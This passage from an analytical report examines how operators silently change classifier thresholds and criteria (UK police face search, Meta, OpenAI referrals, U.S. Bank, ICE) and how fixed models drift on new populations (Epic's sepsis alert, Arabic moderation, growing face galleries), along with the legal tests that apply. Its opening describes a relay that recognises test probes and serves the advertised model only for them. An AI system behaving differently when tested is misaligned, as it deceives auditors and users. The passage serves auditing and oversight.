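A dishonest operator could also recognise likely test questions and send them to the advertised model while sending other requests to a cheaper one, as Cai and colleagues describe. Or it could use the cheaper model for only a random share of requests, which makes the difference harder to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluates a test meant to estimate that share for relays. Testers can make their probes harder to recognise by imitating ordinary traffic and varying the accounts they use, though this makes testing slower and may break the service's rules.

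Testing may break those rules anyway. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere, which had one of the best scores for disclosure, prohibits it explicitly. The other five have broader bans on using the service to compete with them, which could cover benchmarking. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in 2025, and press reports linked the decision partly to benchmarking. Academic auditors are in a different position from competitors, but the wording may still deter them.

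Hartmann and colleagues argue that cheap testing methods have made outside audits feasible and that the remaining obstacles concern governance. This fairly describes Perspective, which returns a score for every text it receives, but not covert monitoring. A chatbot user who writes a threatening message doesn't see the score, and a person walking past a police camera doesn't learn whether the system compared their face with a watch list or how close the match was. Outsiders therefore have no results to record and can't run any of these tests.

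Outsiders might still observe consequences, such as banned accounts. But a ban also depends on reviewers and on the escalation criterion, so a rise in bans wouldn't show that the classifier had changed. Deliberate testing would be risky, because someone who sent invented threats to a chatbot to find out what it flags could lose their account or be reported to the police.

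## Case reports of operators moving thresholds

Because outsiders can't test a covert classifier, they learn about changes to its threshold mainly from leaked documents, inspections, legal settlements and letters to governments. These sources often establish who changed the threshold and why, but they rarely include measurements showing whether the flags got better or worse.

### The Police National Database

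UK police forces use the Police National Database to identify unknown people in images from CCTV, phones and doorbells. An officer submits an image, called a probe, and software made by Cognitec compares it with about 19 million police photographs of people in custody. The software lists the most similar photographs whose scores exceed a threshold, or returns nothing if none do. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month.

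The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned a test of this software in the winter of 2023. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results. Researchers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. They counted how often a search found the right photograph when the person was in the database, and how often it returned a wrong one when the person wasn't.

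| Ethnic group | Wrong face returned, threshold 0.8 | Wrong face returned, threshold 0.9 | Right face found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0% | 87% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a wrong face in 9.9% of searches for Black women who weren't in the database, compared with 0.4% for Black men. The researchers ran only 3,914 searches of this kind across all groups, so the figure for White people reflects at most one or two wrong matches. The ratio between the groups is therefore uncertain, but the gap was statistically significant.

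A threshold of 0.9 removed every wrong match in the test, and therefore the gap in wrong matches between groups. But it also removed some correct matches, more of them for Black people than for White or Asian people.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed its decision the following month.

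Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* gives slightly different dates, taken from a later inspection. In that account, the NPCC told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month. In both accounts, the higher threshold lasted only weeks.

The police and the Home Office did not announce that the NPCC had raised the threshold and then lowered it again. On 4 December 2025 the Home Office published the test results and wrote that, in response, it had bought a replacement algorithm and the police had reissued their training and guidance. Its summary mentioned neither threshold change. Wilding and Boffey revealed both about a week later, from NPCC documents.

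The ICO, the data protection regulator, had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, but it learned of the bias only in the week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In the statement, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called the delay disappointing.

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the reporters which threshold the police were using, but the published figures imply that it was below 0.9. According to the Home Office, the software at its operational setting finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. The laboratory measured a rate of only 91.9% at a threshold of 0.9.

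The reversal was a silent change, though arguably not scope drift, because it restored the criteria the police had used before. This time, the people in charge knew which groups those criteria were more likely to match wrongly.

### Lost leads and wrong matches

Police argued for the reversal partly because they were losing leads. At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% in the share that return a result leaves about 10,500 more searches a month with nothing. In some of those, the right person's photograph may have scored just below the threshold. The NPCC documents describe face search as a "once effective tactic" that had become of limited benefit.

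The probe images police use are also often of lower quality than the National Physical Laboratory's photographs, which were mostly sharp and well posed. The laboratory notes that scores vary with image quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold accordingly. A threshold that misses 8% of correct matches on clear photographs could miss far more on blurred CCTV stills.

The police also argue that people review the software's results before acting on them. A trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer reviews the match and must look for other evidence. If the operator discards a wrong face, the person in the photograph is not harmed. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database.

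Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raises the question of whether the technology is useful only to people who accept its biases. He also pointed out that wrong matches divert police resources. The civil liberties organisation Liberty (2025) called it "deeply troubling" that police kept using a system they knew to be biased.

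A wrong match can make a suspect of anyone whose photograph is in the database. These people usually don't know that a search has taken place. Nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a wrong match, so the absence of reported arrests is weak evidence that the human checks work.

The figures for lost leads are weak evidence too, because many of those leads may have been wrong. A search counts as a possible match whether it returns the right face or ten wrong ones. The police also search about a hundred times as many photographs as the laboratory did, which gives wrong faces many more chances to exceed the threshold.

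Before reversing the decision, the police could have checked this against past searches that led to a confirmed identification, by counting how many of the correct matches scored below the new threshold. The published accounts contain no such count.

Updating the software was another option besides choosing between the two thresholds. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available. Cognitec says the later versions are more accurate and much less biased, although this is the vendor's own claim.

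### The inspection of November 2026

The Home Office had asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to examine how forces use face search. The inspectorate's findings weaken the argument that human checks make up for the software's errors.

According to HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, some less experienced investigators didn't understand that they had to corroborate a possible match. The inspectors, quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, said that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the software and took "inappropriate investigative action".

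A Home Office survey published at the same time suggests that the problem extends beyond a few officers. Biometric Update reports that nearly two-thirds of respondents couldn't recall any training on face recognition in the past year. A match doesn't meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of officers surveyed were wrong or unsure about this. The survey had 779 respondents, only 13% of those eligible, so its figures may not represent all users.

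Audits could have caught such mistakes, since forces must audit 1% of their face search records. LBC reports the NPCC's figures on how the 43 forces in England and Wales complied.

| Audit result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had an auditor who couldn't access the database | 2 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

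So only 12 of the 43 forces are known to have checked enough of their searches. The inspectors also found photographs that the police should have deleted from the database, so some people were at risk of a wrong match only because of poor record-keeping.

The inspectors couldn't be certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says police wrongfully arrested a man in a case involving face search and held him for nine hours, but it doesn't say whether a higher threshold would have prevented the arrest.

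The inspection also undermines the argument about lost leads, which was the NPCC's reason for reversing a measure that reduced bias. Forces generally couldn't show that face search had improved their performance, and often didn't have the data to evaluate it.

Big Brother Watch says the police still use the biased settings. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, says the inspectorate reported 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned a possible match. The share was 56% before the threshold rose, but the two figures may cover different databases, so the increase doesn't show that the threshold has fallen further.

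HMICFRS made 16 recommendations, including a statutory code of practice, better data on outcomes and a new national face recognition system by December 2027. The Home Office also plans legislation. It published its consultation response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), in the same month as the inspection.

### Published settings for live face recognition

Some police forces also use live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and compare their faces with a watch list. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it in March 2026. These forces use different software from the Police National Database, and several publish their thresholds.

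Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* compares the thresholds used by three UK police forces. London's Metropolitan Police has used 0.64 since July 2024, and states in its annual report that its minimum had been 0.6. South Wales Police also uses 0.64, and its policy allows a lower threshold only "with a full rationale" in an application. Essex Police has used 55 since August 2024, but its software comes from another supplier and uses a different scale, so this number can't be compared with the other two.

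The 0.64 setting comes from an earlier National Physical Laboratory test. ID Tech reports that the laboratory found one false positive at 0.62 and none at 0.64, and that there was a statistically significant imbalance between ethnic groups at 0.58 and below. The Metropolitan Police raised its live threshold in the same year that the NPCC raised the threshold for the Police National Database. The Metropolitan Police kept the higher setting and published it.

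When an operator publishes its methods, outsiders can ask whether a threshold is justified. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes how the force tests its software and sets its threshold. The force also commissioned two independent studies of bias, which reached conflicting conclusions. It paused its deployments to work with its supplier on the software and on the force's own procedures.

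These rules are still weak. Dawn Butler, a member of parliament, noted in 2024 that police can lower a threshold without judicial oversight, and requiring a written rationale doesn't change that. The requirement does make someone give a reason, which a reviewer can later check against what happened. An outsider who reads the policy also learns the normal setting, whereas the Home Office and the NPCC would not disclose the one for the Police National Database.

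The difference may arise because a live scan takes place in a public street, where anyone can object to it, while a database search takes place in an office, out of sight of the people whose photographs the software compares.

### Meta's removal thresholds after 7 October 2023

Meta uses classifiers to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram automatically. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza, people posted far more violent images than usual. Meta responded by lowering the threshold at which its classifier for violent and graphic content removes a post. The change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language.

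Meta told the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation, that it had lowered the threshold to put safety first. The lower threshold made violating posts less likely to stay up when human reviewers couldn't keep pace, and Meta accepted that it would mistakenly remove more permitted posts. These details come from the Board's decision *Al-Shifa Hospital*.

Meta has a system that stores videos its staff have judged to break the rules and automatically removes any copies. Meta also announced in its newsroom that it had stopped giving strikes for these removals, because repeated strikes can lead to a suspended account.

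The decision gives no numbers for the old and new thresholds. In October 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported figures for a related system that hides hostile comments. Meta normally hid a comment when the system's confidence that it was hostile was at least 80%. Meta lowered that threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East and to 25% in the Palestinian territories.

Meta described the changes as temporary but had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December, more than two months after the attack.

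The Board's case concerned an Instagram video from the second week of November, which showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. Meta's automated systems removed it under a rule against showing internal organs. Meta rejected the user's appeal, also automatically. After the Board selected the case, Meta conceded that it couldn't tell whether the video showed internal organs, and restored it with a warning screen.

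The Board accepted that a crisis can justify exceptional temporary measures, but concluded that safety concerns don't justify erring towards removal when people post graphic content to condemn or document possible war crimes. It also distinguished November from the first days after the attack, when terrorists had been using social media to broadcast their atrocities. By November, journalists had little access to Gaza, and ordinary users' videos had become an important source of information. The threshold therefore stayed low after the reason for lowering it had weakened.

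The Board thought withholding strikes didn't solve this, because it protects the user's account but doesn't restore the video. It also criticised the lack of human review at both stages, and urged Meta to publish the number of automatic removals under each policy and the share that human reviewers later reverse.

The case doesn't prove that the lower threshold caused the removal. Meta rejected the appeal because its classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules, so the video might have been removed under the old threshold too. The Board wrote only that the change may have made matters worse. The figures the Board asked Meta for could show the overall effect if Meta published them for the weeks before and after the change.

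### OpenAI's referral rule

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI disclosed a looser rule for police referrals. The rule changed the criterion for escalation, whereas Meta changed what its classifier removed. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described the rule in a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026).

According to the letter, human reviewers decided both whether the killer's account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to contact the police. The new rule affects only the second decision. OpenAI consulted mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts about the new rule, and some of them now help with difficult cases.

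OpenAI addresses the classifier separately in the letter, promising to assess "periodically" the thresholds that its automated systems use to detect possible violence. It doesn't say there that it had moved any threshold.

The timing is also unclear. O'Leary's "several months ago" would put the work on the criteria before the shooting, but Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* describes the looser rule as one OpenAI would follow from then on. It also notes that it was unclear whether the rule would apply outside Canada.

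A looser referral rule has no effect on accounts that OpenAI fails to detect. The killer opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but OpenAI discovered this account only after the killer's name became public. In the letter, OpenAI promises to improve that system, a change to detection that could alter which accounts are flagged.

The letter also does not announce a review of other accounts that OpenAI banned under the old rule, some of which may meet the new standard.

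The later evidence doesn't show how much the rule changed in practice. OpenAI published its count of police referrals for the third quarter of 2026 without a baseline, and even a rise could have come from the new rule, a lower detection threshold, or more users making threats. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to publish the numbers of flagged accounts, bans and referrals for periods before and after each change.

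The referral rule might eventually affect the classifier too. If OpenAI trains the classifier on its reviewers' referral decisions, a looser rule would lead the next version to treat vaguer messages as serious. Nothing in the letter indicates that OpenAI does this, but an auditor would need to ask whether it does.

### Alert caps at U.S. Bank

Banks use monitoring software to flag transactions that may involve money laundering. Staff investigate the alerts and report suspicious activity to the government. In February 2018 U.S. Bank agreed to pay US authorities $613 million, largely because it had limited the number of alerts between 2009 and 2014. According to the US Department of Justice, the bank based the limits on how many staff it had instead of on the risk of the transactions, and concealed this from its regulator.

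A cap on alerts acts as a threshold that moves with the traffic. Suppose a bank investigates only the 500 highest-scoring transactions each month. In a quiet month, a transaction that scores 0.7 might be investigated. If the number of suspicious transactions doubles the next month, the cut-off might rise to 0.85, and staff would ignore transactions they would have investigated a month earlier. The number of alerts would stay at 500, so a manager who watched only that number would not notice the change.

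U.S. Bank's staff sampled transactions just below the alert threshold and found evidence that the bank's limits were too strict. According to the Department of Justice, between 30% and 80% of the transactions they reviewed led to a report of suspicious activity, and the bank responded by ending the tests.

The police and the bank therefore erred in opposite directions. The police chose a threshold that produced more leads than they could show to be useful, while the bank limited its alerts to what its staff could handle. Operators can legitimately consider reviewer capacity when they set a threshold, since unread alerts help nobody. But the bank hid its staff shortage from the regulator, which could have required it to hire more people.

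### The immigration agency's missing recommendation

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced a risk assessment tool in 2013 to help officers decide whether to detain people during deportation proceedings. The tool estimated how dangerous a person was and how likely they were to abscond, then recommended detention or release. In June 2018 Reuters reported that ICE had removed the "release" recommendation in 2017 to conform to President Trump's immigration policies. Officers could still override the tool.

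ICE did this without altering the risk scores. The tool stopped recommending release for people with low scores. An audit of the scores' accuracy would therefore have missed the change, just as an audit of OpenAI's classifier would miss a new referral rule.

According to the New York Civil Liberties Union, ICE's New York office released about 47% of people whom the tool rated low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3% in the following two years. Removing the recommendation probably contributed to this fall, but it can't be the only cause, because officers also had new instructions to detain more people.

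### Common features and missing cases

| Operator | Change | Motive | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPCC | Reversed a higher match threshold | Fewer leads | Journalists obtained documents about a year later |
| Meta | Lowered removal thresholds | Surge in violent posts | Press reports and an Oversight Board decision, within about two months |
| OpenAI | Loosened its police referral rule | Threats without a stated target, means or timing | Letter to ministers after a mass shooting |
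| U.S. Bank | Capped money-laundering alerts | Too few staff | Legal settlement, nine years after the caps began |
| ICE | Removed the release recommendation | Presidential policy | Press report about a year later |

An operator could make each of these changes by editing a setting or a rule, without building a new model or collecting training data. The motives had little to do with accuracy. Even the NPCC, which began with a careful accuracy test, reversed its decision because of the number of leads.

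Meta's changes led it to remove more posts and OpenAI's led it to refer a wider range of cases, but U.S. Bank's led it to investigate fewer transactions than it should have. A rule that required approval only for changes that flag more people would not have covered the bank's caps.

None of the operators published the number of correct and wrong decisions before and after the change. The bank came closest to measuring the effect, with its tests below the threshold, but it did not publish the results. The main facts of each case are fairly well established, but the size of the benefit or harm is mostly unknown.

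The cases are also a biased sample, because they include only changes that someone exposed. Journalists obtained documents, a user appealed to the Oversight Board, regulators investigated a bank, and a mass shooting led Canadian ministers to question OpenAI. An operator that lowers a threshold, finds that the classifier now flags too many people and restores the threshold a week later would usually leave no public trace. Nor would an operator that raises a threshold and spares thousands of people a pointless review.

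Harmful changes that nobody has discovered are missing too, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Five exposed cases can't show how often operators move thresholds or whether a typical move does harm. The Metropolitan Police's increase from 0.6 to 0.64 may be closer to an ordinary adjustment, and it is known because the force published it in an annual report.

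## Case reports of fixed models meeting new populations

In all the cases above, somebody edited a setting or a rule, but a flagged set can also change a great deal without any edits. The best-documented example comes from US hospitals at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treated early. Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, supplies a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression model with static coefficients, so the weight it gave each piece of patient data was the same before and during the pandemic.

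In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted this model's alerts in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the data by the date of each hospital's first Covid-19 case. They used a threshold of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
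|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, alerts rose 43% while the number of patients fell 35%.

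This is close to a natural experiment, because an outside event abruptly changed the patients while the model and the threshold stayed the same. The share of patients with an alert had also been steady, at 9% or 10% in each of the eight weeks before the first Covid-19 case. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals without Covid-19. Hospitals also cancelled elective surgery, so they had fewer of their healthier patients and the rest were sicker on average.

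The missing patients can explain only part of the change. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only from 9% to 14%. It couldn't have produced the 410 extra alerts a day, which must have come from sicker patients or from changes in what staff measured and recorded.

Changes in record-keeping can matter a lot. The supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* cites a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time a doctor ordered the test was more important to a predictive model than the result. If hospitals ordered a standard set of tests for every suspected Covid-19 patient, those orders might have raised some models' scores, though nobody has shown that this happened with Epic's model.

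Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so we can't tell from their figures how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Many of the patients were in danger, since more than a quarter of people in hospital with Covid-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. But hospitals had designed their response to the alert for bacterial sepsis, and that response may not suit a viral disease even when the alert correctly identifies a very sick patient.

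### One hospital switches the alert off

The University of Michigan stopped its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient arrived, because nurses said there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision. The paper calls the alerts spurious and explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

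That explanation is plausible, but it comes from the committee itself. One of the letter's authors chaired the committee, and Karandeep Singh co-wrote both the letter and the 24-hospital study, so the two accounts aren't independent.

Switching off the sepsis alert also removed its correct warnings. The loss may have been small, because the model was already weak. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis in a validation study at a large academic hospital. Neither Finlayson and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues report how patients fared without the alerts.

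Slower shifts are harder for staff to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and gave seven more false alarms among the 89 without it. A nurse would be unlikely to notice a change of that size spread over nine years.

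In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital trains on its own patient data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays and found that the new version's accuracy still varied considerably between institutions, and that it had low precision and produced many alerts. Local training also can't prepare a model for a disease that isn't in the hospital's records yet.

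### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram

An operator can also cause an input shift by using a classifier on people who write differently from those in its training data. Meta's Arabic classifiers, for example, must handle many dialects. After the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza, Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to review its moderation, on the Oversight Board's recommendation.

BSR (2022) found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also proactively detected possible violations at a much higher rate in Arabic. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Its policy on dangerous organisations, which partly follows US terrorism law, also affected Arabic speakers more.

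BSR concluded that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Palestinian Arabic is less common, and the training labels came from reviewers who may not have understood it. A classifier trained on those labels would learn the reviewers' mistakes.

This is weaker evidence than the count of sepsis alerts. BSR published no error rates by dialect, and nobody knew what share of posts from the region actually broke the rules. Much else changed at the same time:

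- Meta applied stricter rules to Jerusalem from April, and to all of Israel, the West Bank and Gaza from 13 May.
- The number of cases rose to as much as ten times the usual level on peak days, when Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers.
- A worker at an outside contractor added #AlAqsa to a block list, which hid posts about one of Islam's holiest mosques from search results.

Meta has since changed how it handles dialects. Meta (2023) reported that it would add software to identify a post's dialect, after studying the idea of a dialect-specific classifier. Meta (2025) reported that in November 2024 it began sending posts to the reviewers most likely to understand the dialect used. The company expects fewer errors but gives no error rates from before or after the change. Better reviews could also improve the labels for future classifiers.

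Meta's progress on moderating Hebrew is disputed. Meta marked its work on a Hebrew classifier as complete in September 2023. But an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Meta admitted internally soon after 7 October that it hadn't been using the classifier on Instagram comments because there was too little data. In 2024 the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 wrote that Meta still removed too much content about Palestine and too little inflammatory speech in Hebrew.

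Comparing removals from 2021 and 2025 would be inconclusive because the rules have also changed. Meta (2024) describes replacing its ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations, which critics had found too broad, with a ban on "glorification". In 2025 Meta also dropped the idea of tracking how common hate speech against each protected group is, citing limited resources. That tracking could have shown whether changes in removals reflected changes in what people posted.

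### Face search in a growing gallery

Most face search software compares a probe image with every photograph in a gallery, which is the collection it searches. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from the US standards institute, gives a formula for searches in which the person isn't in the gallery:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

FMR is the false match rate, the chance that one comparison with the wrong person scores above the threshold, and N is the number of photographs. When the result is small, it is roughly N × FMR. The table assumes an FMR of 1 in 10 million.

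| Photographs in the gallery | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 180,000 | 1.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5% |
| 19,000,000 | 85% |

The gallery of 180,000 is about the size of the National Physical Laboratory's test database, and the gallery of 19 million is about the size of the UK's Police National Database. The false match rate is invented, so the last row isn't an estimate for the police's software. Under this formula, an operator who moved from the smaller gallery to the larger one would need a threshold strict enough to cut the false match rate per comparison by a factor of about 105 to keep the 1.8% rate.

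NIST has also run 331,254 searches for people who weren't in its galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million people. It reports that larger galleries tend to produce higher scores for wrong faces because they contain more people who look alike. However, a significant minority of algorithms don't follow this pattern, and some adjust their scores to keep the rate of false matches constant as the gallery grows. Because algorithms differ, an operator has to test its own software.

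The chance of a false match depends on the gallery's demographic make-up as well as its size. In a simplified case that NIST describes, false matches happen only between people of the same demographic group. Doubling the number of photographs of young men would then roughly double the chance of a false match for young men and leave everyone else's unchanged. An operator who tracked only the overall rate would underestimate the effect on young men.

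Worse images can cause the opposite error. Pangelinan and Bhatta (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, set a threshold under good conditions and kept it for 36 combinations of gallery and image quality. As quality fell, the threshold correctly identified fewer than 2% of the cases where the person was in the gallery, but almost all of the cases where the person was absent. They propose checking instead whether several independently trained algorithms pick the same person as the best match. For poor images, this worked as well as a threshold tuned separately for each condition.

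### What an operator can monitor

An operator can watch for input shift in the classifier's input data, its flags, and the labels that arrive later. Staff reports can also help; Michigan, for example, acted on complaints from nurses.

Tracking flags takes little effort, but the operator has to choose the right measure. In the week after the first Covid-19 case, the number of sepsis alerts fell slightly while the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 11%. A hospital that tracked only the number of alerts would have noticed the change later. Separate rates for each group, language or site can reveal changes that do not show up in the total.

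Average accuracy can hide a shift. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after Covid-19 appeared. The average AUC of a classifier for 14 conditions barely changed during the first wave. A statistical test that compared recent images and classifier outputs with earlier ones detected the shift, though with a delay.

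An average over 14 conditions can stay level while accuracy improves for some and declines for others. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, the averages moved by less than 3%, but accuracy on individual conditions was more likely to reveal the change. The same could happen to a content classifier whose operator averages its accuracy over threats, harassment and self-harm.

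Tests on inputs and outputs need a lot of data. With samples of 500 X-rays, the test never detected an increase in the share of male patients. With 4,000, it detected the change only when the increase reached 40%. Some small providers would need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

These tests can also raise alarms about harmless changes. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. Monitoring the classifier's internal representation of the images raised alarms in 97% of cases, compared with 52% for monitoring its outputs. In six further tests, they changed the internal representation without changing the outputs, and only the internal monitor raised an alarm, doing so every time. These six tests show that an alarm doesn't always mean harm, but the percentages may not apply elsewhere because neither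 of the two main classifiers met the accuracy standard set in advance.

Outputs are the better guide to questions of scope because they determine who is flagged. But they can't reveal a change in what a flag means, as when a threatening phrase becomes a song lyric. Detecting that requires labels, which often arrive late or cover only flagged items. Kore and colleagues suggest using tests that don't need labels to decide when to collect new ones. A messaging service could respond to an alarm by having reviewers label a fresh sample that includes unflagged messages.

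### Whether an operator who changes nothing has changed the scope

An operator can argue that it was given permission to apply a rule, and that the rule hasn't changed. If a city permits a classifier to flag threats and a riot doubles the number of threats, the operator should expect twice as many correct flags, which is what the city agreed to. Requiring new approval whenever conditions change would also interrupt monitoring in emergencies, when it may be most useful.

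The opposing argument is that people approve what a system does, which depends on the people it monitors as well as on its code. A council that approved face search after seeing a 1.8% chance of a false match didn't approve an 85% chance. The effect on a person wrongly flagged is the same whether the operator lowered the threshold or enlarged the gallery.

The opposing argument is stronger when a classifier begins to flag a recognisable new kind of person or content that the authorised wording doesn't cover. Its effective criteria have then changed, which is scope drift even if the code is identical. A rise in correct flags or a few more scattered errors would not count as scope drift. On this view, it is unclear whether the sepsis case was scope drift, because nobody measured how many of the extra alerts were for patients without sepsis.

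Often the operator has changed something, for example by adding photographs to a gallery or using an Arabic classifier on another dialect. These are decisions, and the operator can test their effects beforehand. The Michigan hospital didn't choose the pandemic, so it would be unfair to blame it for the first week of extra alerts. But leaving the alerts on after the nurses complained would also have been a decision.

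## What courts and statutes require when criteria change

When a classifier's criteria change, the law may require a human review, a new assessment or a new authorisation. A legal requirement is not evidence that operators comply, as the missing police audits of face searches showed.

The three European texts that address changing criteria most directly are an EU judgment on screening air passengers, a human-rights judgment on intelligence agencies' search terms, and the EU's AI Act. The two judgments concern surveillance by states, so they don't directly govern a chatbot company that monitors its own users.

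### The air-passenger ruling

Under an EU directive, airlines send booking data to a police unit in each country. The unit can compare passengers with databases of wanted people or with "pre-determined criteria". *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), by the legal scholar Janneke Gerards, quotes the European Commission's example of such criteria, a passenger who paid cash for a last-minute ticket on a common drug-trafficking route. If the software finds a match, a person must review it before the unit passes the name to other authorities.

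A Belgian human-rights group challenged this system. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out AI in self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", in particular the criteria and their weighting (paragraph 194).

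Changing the weights can change who gets flagged even if the list of criteria stays the same. Suppose late booking counts for 2 points, cash payment for 3 and a suspicious route for 4, and the software flags anyone with at least 7. A passenger who books late and pays cash has 5 points. If the software learns to give cash payment 5 points, the same passenger has 7 and is flagged.

The court's main concern was that if nobody can tell why a program matched a passenger, the human reviewer can't properly check the match and the passenger can't effectively challenge it in court.

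### Three readings of "pre-determined"

Lawyers disagree about how much paragraph 194 prohibits. According to another post, from Verfassungsblog (2023), the paragraph's exact scope is debatable, but the court clearly insists on meaningful human involvement.

Some lawyers read the paragraph as a ban on machine learning in passenger screening. The court put "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", as if they were the same, and a complex model can be opaque even if it never changes after deployment. But if the court had meant to ban all machine learning, it would have had no reason to mention human intervention or review.

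On a narrower reading, the paragraph prohibits only updates that nobody reviews. Gerards finds it "rather ambiguous" but thinks it seems to allow machine learning under very strict conditions. Evelien Brouwer's *Challenging Bias and Discrimination in Automated Border Decisions* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) also describes a ban on modification without human intervention or review. It applies the ban to the development of the criteria and their weights, as does *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, so the ban would cover software that proposes new criteria as well as software that screens passengers.

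The ruling can also be read as requiring explainable criteria. The CJEU requires that passengers be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. The authorities may still withhold the criteria themselves during the administrative procedure, and Brouwer asks how passengers could then judge their chances in court. If the case reaches court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk.

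The table applies each reading to a classifier built with machine learning.

| Change | Ban on machine learning | Ban on unreviewed updates | Demand for explainable criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining, signed off by an official | Fails | Passes if the official really reviews the update | Depends on whether anyone can explain the new version |
| An official moves the threshold | Fails because of the model | Passes | The threshold is easy to explain, but the score may not be |
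| An official edits the policy prompt | Fails because of the model | Passes, unless the base model also changes without review | The prompt is readable, but the model may not follow it |
| Input shift | Fails because of the model | Passes, because the criteria stay the same | No easier or harder to explain than before |

The wording of paragraph 194 best supports a ban on unreviewed updates. The requirement for explanations comes mostly from other paragraphs, so a classifier may have to meet both requirements.

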